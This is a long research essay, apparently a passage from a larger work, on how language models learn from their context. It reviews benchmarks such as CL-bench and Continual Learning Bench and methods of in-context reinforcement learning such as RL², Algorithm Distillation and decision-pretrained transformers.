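Invented material avoids this problem. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released CL-bench, which tests what they call context learning. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some contexts entirely, such as the laws and court cases of a fictional country, altered real material for others, for instance by changing scientific definitions, and drew the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000.

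One context is the manual for an imaginary drone delivery service. The user wants a drone to carry hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to use a command that isn't in the manual to skip the safety checks. The model should refuse to use that command and instead write a safe plan using commands from the manual. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires and never specified the drone or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

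A model solves a CL-bench task only if it meets every criterion, and the average task has 16.6 of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about a quarter of such tasks. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model learned almost nothing from the text.

A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the contexts. Ten leading models given the contexts solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

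| Kind of context | Example | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Laws of a fictional country | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Systems of rules | A new programming language | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | Data from an experiment | 11.8% | 18.1% |

These scores come from models from around the end of 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Tencent reports "solid gains" in context learning for its newer model, *Hy3 preview*. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice on a different test, in which models play a board game ten times. The February results are more useful for comparing how models do when they read the context and when they don't, and newer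 models are unlikely to reverse that difference.

That contrast is strong evidence that the models needed the text, but it slightly overstates how much of the knowledge was new. One criterion that Dou and colleagues quote requires the production budget of a Star Wars film "as stated in Source 1". A model might well know the film's budget from training without knowing what figure Source 1 gave. Because missing one criterion fails the whole task, a model could know a good part of the material and still score near zero without the context. This doubt does not apply to the invented laws and languages.

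Dou and colleagues also conclude that models find it harder to discover a law in data than to apply one that the text states. Their detailed results support this less clearly than the table suggests, because the bottom row combines three kinds of task. On one of them, drawing conclusions from experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both higher than their scores on the whole benchmark. The other two kinds lowered the average. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8% of the tasks with records of observations, and most models solved fewer than 11% of those with simulated environments. Running a simulation in one's head is difficult even for someone who knows all its rules, so the low scores there may have little to do with discovering laws.

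Comparing two kinds of legal task gives better evidence that presentation matters. In the first, the context set out regulations like a reference manual, and the model had to find and apply the right provision. Every model solved over 29% of these tasks. In the second, the model had to advise on a complicated case, which required more judgment about which parts of the text were relevant. Models did much worse on these, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower.

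### Why models fail to use what they have read

Models failed on CL-bench mainly by ignoring relevant parts of the context (55% to 66% of failures) or misapplying them (60% to 66%), and many answers contained both errors. Better models ignored context less often, but misapplied it nearly as often as weaker ones. Models also failed more often on longer inputs. Having GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

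Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, tried to reduce these errors by having a model prepare notes on the context before it saw the real tasks. Their method works like a student writing practice exams:

1. One copy of the model reads the context and writes practice tasks with criteria for marking them.
2. A second copy attempts the tasks, using the context and a file of notes that it builds up as it goes.
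3. A third copy marks the answers.
4. When the second copy fails, further copies work out what it missed and revise its notes. When it succeeds, they revise a separate file of advice for the copy that writes the tasks, so that the next ones are harder.

After several rounds, the practice tasks tended to become extreme, and so did the notes. The method therefore compares the notes from every round and keeps the version that works best on a mix of easy and hard tasks. That version goes into the prompt along with the context when the model takes the real test, and the model's weights stay the same throughout.

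On CL-bench, the notes raised GPT-5.1's score by 4.7 points, to 25.8%. GPT-4.1 gained 5.4 points and GPT-5.2 gained 3.2. GPT-5.1's gain looks smaller beside the 23.7% that Dou and colleagues measured when it reasoned at length without notes. But everything in the notes came from the context or the model's own weights, so the improvement must have come from better use of knowledge that was already available. At least some failures on CL-bench were therefore failures of elicitation, and the benchmark's scores underestimate what the models could learn from the text.

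In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem inside the network. They placed common words at random on an invisible grid, so that "city" might sit two squares above "wing". The model read a long sequence of these words, each next to the previous one on the grid. It could not have learned the words' positions in training, because the researchers reassigned them for every test.

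To see whether the model had picked up the layout, they compared its internal vectors for the words. One of their measures is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the vector for word i, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and both sums run over all pairs. A low value means that neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose three words stand in a row and each vector is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, in the same order as the words, E is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or one third. If they are 0, 2 and 1, E is (4 + 1)/6, or five sixths. In the four open models that Lepori and colleagues tested (three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2), E generally fell as the sequence grew longer, so the vectors came to reflect the grid.

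The models could use this layout only in some circumstances. They reliably continued the sequence with a neighbouring word when the answer came directly after it. When the sequence was in the user's message and the answer had to begin a few formatting tokens later, they often failed, although the vectors reflected the grid just as well. In a harder test, the models were given the sequence, then about ten examples of a rule such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They got about 40% right on a 16-word grid and generally less on larger ones. For a rule that moves only one square, a model could get about 30% right by naming any word that had appeared next to the given one.

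Lepori and colleagues then stated the coordinates of every word outright. Some models now got over 75% right on the 16-word grid, so they could infer the rule from the examples. They had also encoded the layout, but mostly failed to combine it with the rule. When the grid words appeared again in the examples of the rule, the words' vectors reflected the layout less faithfully than before. Leading closed models that reason in writing before they answer did better, but not reliably. Writing the layout down may help them because it turns information implicit in the vectors into text they can read.

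These experiments are difficult to explain with either of the simpler views. The models had acquired meanings that were not in their weights, which contradicts the selection view. But they often couldn't produce the answer even though the context contained everything necessary for it, so anyone who holds the supply view has to explain what was missing. The results fit the third view best, since stating the coordinates plainly helped so much. The same was true of the regulations in CL-bench and the list of grammatical features for Kalamang.

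### Separating new knowledge from the skill of using it

A model can't have learned in training the laws of a country invented afterwards, or the position of a word on a random grid. If it answers questions about them correctly with the context and fails without it, the context supplied the knowledge. The claim that prompts only bring out what is latent in the weights is therefore false for knowledge, unless "latent" is defined so broadly that it covers anything the model gets right.

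A defender of the selection view can still make the narrower claim that the text supplies facts and the model applies them with skills it gained in training. Dou and colleagues similarly describe the knowledge in their benchmark, CL-bench, as new and the reasoning capabilities as the model's own. This is plausible for much of the benchmark, but they did not test it. Some of the contexts also include procedures, and it is hard to say whether a model that follows an unfamiliar procedure has gained a fact or a skill.

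*CLBench-V*, a July 2026 benchmark that includes images, scores acquiring knowledge and applying it separately, and different models did best on each. This hints that a model can be good at one without being as good at the other. A proper test would have to vary what the model learned in training, as Petrov and colleagues did with their small networks. Translation would be a good skill to test. Researchers could train two models on the same text, but remove from the second model's text everything that pairs one language with another, including translations, bilingual dictionaries and language textbooks. Both models would know several languages, but only the first would have practiced translating.

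The researchers would then invent a language and test each model with two prompts. The first would contain only a word list and some sentence pairs, and the second would add step-by-step instructions for translating, such as how to look up a word and where to put the verb. Suppose that with the first prompt the trained translator scores 40 and the other model 15. The 25-point gap measures how much practice in translating adds when both models have the same knowledge. If the instructions raise the other model to 35 and leave the trained translator at 40, they have supplied most of a skill that training did not build. If the other model stays at 15, the skill probably has to be in the weights. Training additional models on 1% or 10% of the bilingual text would show whether the need for instructions fades gradually as practice increases, as the third view implies.

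The filtering is the weak point, because it would miss some translations and the second model could learn something much like translation from other text, such as English dictionaries or computer code with comments in plain English. If the second model did well with the instructions, a defender of the selection view could say that the instructions only brought out a general skill of replacing one expression with another. The researchers would need to agree before the experiment on which skills count as the same, and remove the training text for all of them.

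## How a network with fixed weights can do reinforcement learning in its context

The Kalamang grammar and the drone manual helped a model only because people had already written down what it needed to know. A model that can act can also get information by trying something and seeing what happens. If it improves this way while its weights stay fixed, it may find a solution that nobody put in its prompt.

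Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that earns a high total reward, which requires exploration, or trying actions whose results are still uncertain. Usually, a program improves the policy by adjusting the network's weights after each batch of experience.

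In-context reinforcement learning leaves the weights alone and lets the record of experience grow. In the notation of *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses action aₜ with probability

π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, Cₜ),

where θ stands for the weights, sₜ for the current state and Cₜ for the context. After each step, the latest state, action and reward go onto the end of the context. The function π_θ never changes, but one of its inputs does, so the same state can lead to a different action later on. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual explanation, which is that each pass through the network carries out some learning algorithm on the record. The sign of this is that performance improves as the record gets longer.

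### A bandit with two arms

The simplest case is a "bandit", a slot machine with several arms. Suppose it has two, A and B. Each pays one coin or nothing. An arm's chance of paying is fixed, but the player doesn't know it, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After w wins and l losses on an arm, the best estimate of that chance is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), the same rule as for the coin flips earlier.

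Always pulling the arm with the higher estimate can make a player settle on the worse arm. If B really pays 90% of the time but fails on its first pull, its estimate drops to 1/3. A player who then finds that A pays 60% of the time may never try B again. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this by choosing each arm with the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far.

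| Context so far | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Probability of pulling B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A paid once | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |
| A paid twice | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
| A paid twice, B failed once | 0.75 | 0.33 | 10% |
| A paid twice and failed six times, B failed once | 0.30 | 0.33 | 51% |

A network with fixed weights that produced the last column from the first would be doing reinforcement learning in its context. Getting a network to do this is difficult, and copying an expert, the obvious method, doesn't work.

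An expert who already knows which arm is better pulls it every time, so the expert's records read A, A, A, A or B, B, B, B, whatever the rewards. A network trained to predict the next action in these records only needs to repeat the last one. On a new bandit, it will pick an arm at random and stay with it, even if that arm never gives a reward. Someone who is still learning leaves a different record, such as a failure on A, a switch to B, two wins and another pull of B. A network has to take the rewards into account to predict these choices.

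### Training a memory to do the learning

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used no records to copy. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a vector of numbers as its memory. This memory acts as a summary of the context. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network attempt the task several times. At each step it receives its last action and reward along with the new observation, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next.
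3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over all the attempts.
4. Draw another task.

In symbols, training maximises the average over tasks of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where γ is slightly below 1 and the sum runs over all the attempts at one task. Exploring on the first attempt can therefore increase the total by leading to more reward on later attempts. The weights stay the same during a task, so any improvement between attempts has to come from the memory. The name RL² refers to two learning algorithms, a slow one that changes the weights and a fast one that runs in the memory. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) presented much the same idea at about the same time.

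Duan and colleagues compared the frozen network with methods people designed for bandits. One of these, the Gittins index, is the best strategy for a player who can play forever and values later coins less. The scores are average total rewards on new bandits.

| Arms and pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
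| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins index in the hardest case. A network of the same design matched the index when it was trained on actions chosen using the index, so the shortfall came from the slow training rather than the memory's capacity.

In a harder test, an agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only from the inside. It trained on 1,000 layouts, with two attempts at each, and was tested on 1,000 others. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so the agent was using what it had learned about the maze. With further attempts, the average rose again to about 43. Training had rewarded learning over only two attempts, and the agent's ability to improve seems to have been limited to those two.

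### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on the records of learners. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

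L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where n counts the tasks, hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards in task n, and oₜ is the latest observation. The learner that produced the record kept getting better, so an accurate prediction of its next action has to be slightly better than the actions in the context. When the transformer acts on a new task, its own actions fill the context, and it keeps predicting the next improvement.

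In one environment, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000. The frozen transformer learned to do nearly as well as possible on tasks that were mostly new to it. It also learned in a 3D maze from images alone. A transformer trained the same way on experts' records failed to explore in most environments. Laskin and colleagues also started both transformers from a mediocre demonstration in a simpler room. The one trained on experts' records stayed at about the level of the demonstration, while the one trained on learners' records improved until it was nearly optimal.

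Two details suggest that the transformer had picked up a way of learning rather than a set of habits. First, it needed a context of two to four episodes to learn well, which is about what it takes to compare one attempt with another. Second, it could learn faster than the algorithm it had copied. When the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the training records, improvement in those records was ten times as steep, and the transformer needed less experience than the original algorithm. The algorithm ended up performing slightly better, but it used separate weights for every task.

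### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) also removed the learner from the training data. Each training example for their decision-pretrained transformer contains a set D of past states, actions and rewards from one task, a state s from the same task, and the best action a* in s. The actions in D can be chosen at random. The transformer learns to predict a* from s and D by minimising −log M_θ(a* | s, D), with D cut off at every possible length. In a new task, it starts with D empty, draws an action from its prediction, adds the result to D and repeats.

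Nothing in this objective mentions exploration, yet the transformer explores, because it can't know the best action from a small amount of experience. Its best prediction is the average over training tasks from the Bayesian argument for selection, with π*_τ, the best policy for task τ, as the expert:

P(a* | s, D) = Σ P(τ | D) π*_τ(a* | s).

Drawing an action from this average is equivalent to picking a task according to how well it fits the evidence and acting as if it were the real one. This is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in the case of bandits. On the two-armed bandit, an ideal model of this kind would produce exactly the last column of the table above.

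On bandits with five arms, the transformer did about as well as the best standard methods, even at noise levels not used in training. In a dark room with 20 goals left out of training, it was given records of random wandering that earned an average total reward of 1.1, and it earned an average of 61.5. In another set of bandits, whose payoffs followed a hidden pattern, the transformer learned to exploit the pattern and clearly did better than Thompson sampling, which had produced the training records but ignored the pattern. The transformer was trained with the best actions as labels, which someone has to work out for every training task, but labels from another trained agent worked nearly as well.

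The equivalence with posterior sampling assumes that the transformer fits its training data perfectly. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalence on the original design and two variants. The order of past pulls should make no difference to a posterior sampler, but sorting them by reward changed the transformers' choices. New experience also shouldn't shift a posterior sampler's choices in a direction predictable from its past experience, since it should already have made that shift. The two variants that the researchers could test for this nearly always failed, even where they earned about as much as Thompson sampling. Each test used 5,000 bandits or continuations, enough to detect very small deviations, so the results show that the transformers are not exact posterior samplers, though they may still be close. The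 results also show that a network can learn well from rewards without following Bayes' rule exactly.

### How far the learning reaches

All three methods can produce a network that learns within a family of similar tasks. The early systems may have handled only a narrow range of new tasks because they identified the training task most like each new one and then acted as if it were that task. This explanation, from Moeini and colleagues, applies the selection view to agents.

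*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, is the largest test of how far this kind of learning can go. Their Adaptive Agent combines the RL² approach with a transformer. It acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world where each task has its own rules. In one task, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find them. A program chose the training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, favouring those the agent could only just learn.

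The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra attempts raised its score on over 80% of them. The agent kept improving up to 13 attempts, although training had never allowed more than six, so it did not show the limit seen in the RL² mazes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did. People could solve a few tasks that the agent could not. One of these, Spacer Tool, requires using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

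More recent systems cover more kinds of task, but they still succeed mostly on tasks close to those they were trained on. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-pretrained transformer on 209 tasks in ten domains, such as driving, robot hands and heating systems, and tested it on 46 others. With demonstrations in its context, it reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's level on new tasks in four domains. Without demonstrations, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were two sets of robot tasks in which the test required different kinds of movement from those in training. The model can't work in a wholly new domain, because each group of tasks needs its own input and output layers. Its high scores are also an unreliable measure of how much it learns from its context, because on training tasks in several domains it was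 close to the demonstrator's level from the first episode and had little left to learn.

Other methods have made progress on new kinds of movement. *METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40% above those of competing methods on robot tasks from families not seen in training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that adapts to new goals in new environments. In one test, an agent trained on 10,000 environments with a single reward, for walking, could then pursue other rewards. In another, with robot arms, the researchers drew the new targets from places that agents had already reached while exploring, so reaching them did not require new behaviour.

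How much a network learns from its context seems to depend on the variety in its training. The Adaptive Agent did better on new tasks when it trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the difference was larger for a larger network. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) separates recognising a familiar environment from learning a new one, much as Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning, and finds that learning requires both varied training environments and a long enough context. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) finds that variety reduced the drop in performance when the tasks changed, but that large amounts made it harder for agents to keep learning new kinds of task through further training.

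### Whether the policy was already in the weights

In all of these systems, training put the learning procedure into the weights. Critics object that researchers explicitly train such networks to learn from rewards. Moeini and colleagues accept that this may be true of networks that copy records, but say it isn't true of RL², where training rewards only good actions and the network develops its own way of producing them. The difference hardly matters here, because the procedure is in the weights either way. Whether a language model acquires such a procedure from ordinary training is a separate question. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) reports that training across episodes can strengthen it.

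Before its first move in Dark Key-to-Door, the network has no information about where the key and the door are. Identifying one of the 6,561 tasks takes about 12.7 bits, all of which come from what happens when the agent moves. For most test tasks, no training record showed an agent walking to that key and then to that door. On the supply view, the context has therefore supplied the new policy that the procedure arrives at, although no one wrote that policy down.

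On the selection view, the policy lay within the range of the training tasks. With nearly 2,000 training tasks and 81 squares, the key and the door must each have been on every square about 20 times on average. The network had practised walking to every square, and it used the rewards only to find which two to combine. The guarantee that Lee and colleagues prove for their transformer has a similar limit. It caps the reward lost while learning at an amount proportional to C√K, where K is the number of episodes and C is the largest ratio of a task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. If a test task never came up in training, C is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the lost reward.

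*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another of Laskin and colleagues' experiments to argue against this reading. In training, the good arms of a ten-armed bandit were odd-numbered 95% of the time, and in testing they were even-numbered 95% of the time. The transformer still learned nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, while RL² did not. According to the paper, memorised training tasks can't explain this, so the network must be running a learning algorithm. This is a good argument against simple habits but a weaker one against the selection view, because good even-numbered arms did sometimes appear in training. A predictor that starts at odds of 19 to 1 against them needs only a little more evidence to favour them.

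A stronger counterexample would be an agent that learns something quite unlike its training. Moeini and colleagues mention one that trained on controlling a simulated four-legged "ant" and could then balance a pole on a moving cart. But its developers had made the training much broader by randomly scrambling the ant's senses and controls to create more tasks. The Adaptive Agent's failure with Spacer Tool is some evidence against this kind of learning, though it is a single task and the agent may have needed more attempts.

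An experiment in a world like XLand could separate these explanations. Researchers would remove every task in which one object has to move another, train an agent on the rest, then freeze its weights and give it hundreds of attempts at the removed tasks. A copy would get the same number of attempts, but its weights could change. If both failed, the tasks would be too hard to learn from that much experience. If only the frozen agent failed, its learning procedure would be confined to the range of its training, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning. If the frozen agent succeeded, the selection view would hold only if using a tool counted as a combination of moves the agent already knew.

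## Whether language models improve by trial and error across a long context

Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the records of learners, so its ability to learn from its own record is not very surprising. Nobody trains general language models specifically on such records, but ordinary text contains some, like forum threads in which someone tries one repair after another and reports what happened. A model might pick up from these the habit of learning by trial and error.

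A language model's score can rise as attempts and rewards fill its context, even if the model hasn't improved by trial and error. More attempts give it more chances of a lucky success. They can also uncover facts, such as which drawer holds a key, that the model could have used from the start if somebody had told it. Or the model may arrive at a better policy, meaning that it acts better than it would if it merely knew those facts. Extra chances add nothing to what a model can do. Facts add knowledge, as the Kalamang word list did, while a better policy would come closest to a new skill.

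### Attempts with a number attached

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave ordinary language models a number after each attempt and no other feedback. Their loop is simple:

1. The model reads a task description and writes an answer.
2. A scorer gives the answer a number.
3. The program adds the answer and the number, labelled "Reward", to the context.
4. The model tries again with its earlier answers and rewards in view.

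The prompt alternates between instructing the model to give an answer unlike any before it and instructing it to give the best answer it can, based on the highest-scoring earlier answers. In a second version, the model chooses which instruction to follow.

One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, a player given 4, 7, 8 and 8 could answer (7 − 8/8) × 4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried 100 problems and also produced the rewards, by rating each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The methods with repeated attempts got credit for a problem if any attempt solved it.

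| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| One attempt with long reasoning | 47% |
| Independent attempts (best-of-N) | 49% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 47% |
| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its scored attempts) | 44% |
| Rewards in context, model chooses when to explore | 84% |
| Rewards in context, alternating instructions | 90% |

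This way of scoring favours variety. If GPT-4.1 had a 6% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of the problems at least once. The actual independent attempts solved only 49%, so the model must have kept making the same mistakes on many problems. An instruction to try something different might fix this repetition without any learning from rewards.

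Song and colleagues removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. Asking only for different answers, with no rewards shown, gave much worse results. Results also got worse when every reward was set to zero or when only the last three attempts stayed in the context. Always asking for the best answer, with the rewards shown, did about as well as the full method. So the rewards seem to matter, not just the repeated attempts. The zeros are an imperfect control, though, because on a scale where 0 means "impossible" they mark every attempt as hopeless. Shuffling the real rewards among the attempts would be a cleaner control, because the context would look the same but the numbers would be useless.

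Even so, the improvement at the Game of 24 can't have come from new knowledge. The same model wrote the answers and the rewards, so nothing about the problems entered the context from outside. The loop is an impressive case of elicitation, because it got GPT-4.1 to make better use of its own judgment. Si and colleagues did the same for models on CL-bench by having them write notes.

Other tasks did give the model outside information. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation, GPT-4.1 mini carried out 30 kinds of science experiment and earned points for reaching subgoals. After enough attempts, the loop beat the other methods by about 20%. But the context also included what the model had seen in each room, so the model may just have remembered where things were.

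Another test came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. The model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training ended, and the reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it had reproduced. Best-of-N and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the loop was still improving after 200 rounds. The model must have learned about the hidden text from its scores. But these were facts about one abstract, and the model might have been no better at writing the next.

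Song and colleagues' results include several ties and a few losses against Self-Refine and Reflexion, although they write that their method beat both in all settings. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, their method raised Qwen3-32B's score without reasoning from 22.5% to 46.7%, while Self-Refine reached 43.3%. With reasoning switched on, Self-Refine scored 83.3% and their method 80.0%. On a set of 30 problems, each of these gaps between the two methods amounts to one problem.

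They also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B as it wrote short stories. In 29% of these heads, attention to an earlier story was correlated with that story's reward, compared with the 5% they would expect by chance. This is consistent with the network processing rewards. But if stories improve over time, the high-scoring ones also tend to come later in the context, so the correlation may reflect many heads attending more to recent text.

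### Harder cases for learning from rewards

Earlier results were less encouraging. In 2024, Monea and colleagues found that naive versions of in-context reinforcement learning failed because the models explored too little. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems the same year. According to Song and colleagues, the work on bandits often needed artificial interventions, and language models still could not compete with standard algorithms.

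Song and colleagues told their model when to explore, which may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since asking only for the best answer worked about as well. The tasks also differ in what a model can use besides the rewards. A model that fails at the Game of 24 can check its own arithmetic, and it learned a great deal about numbers in training. With a new bandit, the rewards are its only evidence about which arm is better, and they are noisy, so it has to keep trying an arm that failed once. A bandit is therefore a purer test of learning from rewards, and the language models of 2024 did badly at it.

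Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, used no outside reward. For each test question, their program finds similar questions and has the model answer each one eight times. It treats the most common answer as correct, tells the model whether each answer matched, and asks it to write feedback on its reasoning. After up to ten practice questions, the model answers the test question, again by majority vote. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, an easier set of competition problems.

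Voting alone can raise accuracy, because correct answers match each other while wrong answers tend to differ. The effect of practice should therefore be measured against a vote among the same number of answers produced without it. Jiang and colleagues found that random or dissimilar practice questions helped less than similar ones. Voting can't explain that difference, but similar questions might help even without rewards. More practice was not always better. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AMC was below its starting level after six practice questions and again after ten, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to interference from the growing context.

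### Measuring the gain from experience

In most of these experiments, a model retries a single problem. In June 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI released Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether a model's experience with some problems helps it solve others. (It is unrelated to the CL-bench of Dou and colleagues.) The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains: fixing bugs in software, monitoring radio signals, estimating survival from an invented disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales.

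Each domain has a hidden structure that an agent can find only by working through the sequence. In the database, for example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 queries before it answers each question, and it earns more if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

To measure the gain, the benchmark runs each system through the problems both with its accumulated experience and starting afresh every time. To compare domains, it divides the gain by the room for improvement:

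normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without).

On the database, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 out of 1 with experience and 0.205 without it. Its normalised gain was about 44% (0.346 of a possible 0.795). Both versions get one try at each problem, so a gain can't come from having more attempts to choose from.

The scores below are from Snorkel AI's leaderboard as of 25 November 2026, averaged over the six domains. Reward is scaled so that 0% is GPT-5.4's performance without experience and 100% is the reference maximum.

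| What the system keeps | Model | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| History, condensed when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Stored memories, the ten most relevant at a time (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% |
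| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| History, condensed when long (Codex) | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% |

Plain in-context learning, which keeps the full history, earned the highest reward with both models. The benchmark's developers conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is less clear for gain, because Mem0 did better than the full history with GPT-5.4. In the accompanying paper the two are level, at 20.2% and 20.1%, with wide margins of error. Notes and playbooks did worse on both measures, perhaps because a model has to select what to write down before it is clear what will matter.

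The domains also differ in what there is to learn. In the radio task, the agent has to report every transmitter in a frequency band, including those that are currently silent. Without experience, all twelve systems scored 0.22 out of 1 per scan, since a scan doesn't show silent transmitters. With the full history, GPT-5.4 scored 0.51. Here the agent clearly improved by gathering facts, because it mainly had to remember what it had already seen.

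Poker depends more on policy. The opponents follow fixed rules. One, for instance, calls every bet. A player has to notice such patterns and work out how to profit from them. Five of the twelve systems won less with experience than without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes won 1.0 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand with experience and 2.6 without. The best system won only 2.9, compared with 9.5 for an expert strategy based on the opponents' rules. Each system played the version without experience only once, so luck may account for some of these differences, but there is little sign that the models learned to exploit their opponents.

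In some cases the agents overreacted to their latest result. One agent judged that it had forecast too many sales of king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. That turned out too low, and a round later it predicted growth from 321 to 580. The true growth rate was constant, and a forecaster who averaged over the whole record would have changed their forecasts much less.

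Each sequence also switches conditions at least once, for example by introducing a new poker opponent. Snorkel AI and the university researchers therefore measured the gain on the first problem after a switch separately from the gain on the rest. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on those first problems. It apparently adapted to each set of conditions but carried little over to the next, as would be expected if it had gathered facts about those particular conditions rather than a more general policy.

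The leaderboard does not include the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially with practice in the board-game test that Ou describes, which suggests that the leading models would gain more than those on the leaderboard.

### When a changed context is enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares changing a model's context with changing its weights. It tests eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, over sequences of tasks. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, revise only the prompt. GEPA rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE is the playbook method from the leaderboard. Four others change all the weights, and the remaining two compress the context or make small temporary updates.

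In one sequence, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA quickly improved performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement was gone once it had moved on to biology. Only SDFT, a form of fine-tuning in which the model at each stage also learns to stay close to its previous version, ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

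The losses under GEPA differ from the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause. GEPA rewrote the finance prompt to suit biology but left the weights unchanged, so restoring the old prompt would restore the old performance. A system could avoid the loss by storing one prompt for each kind of task and picking the right one. When fine-tuning overwrites a skill, the old performance can be restored this way only if someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

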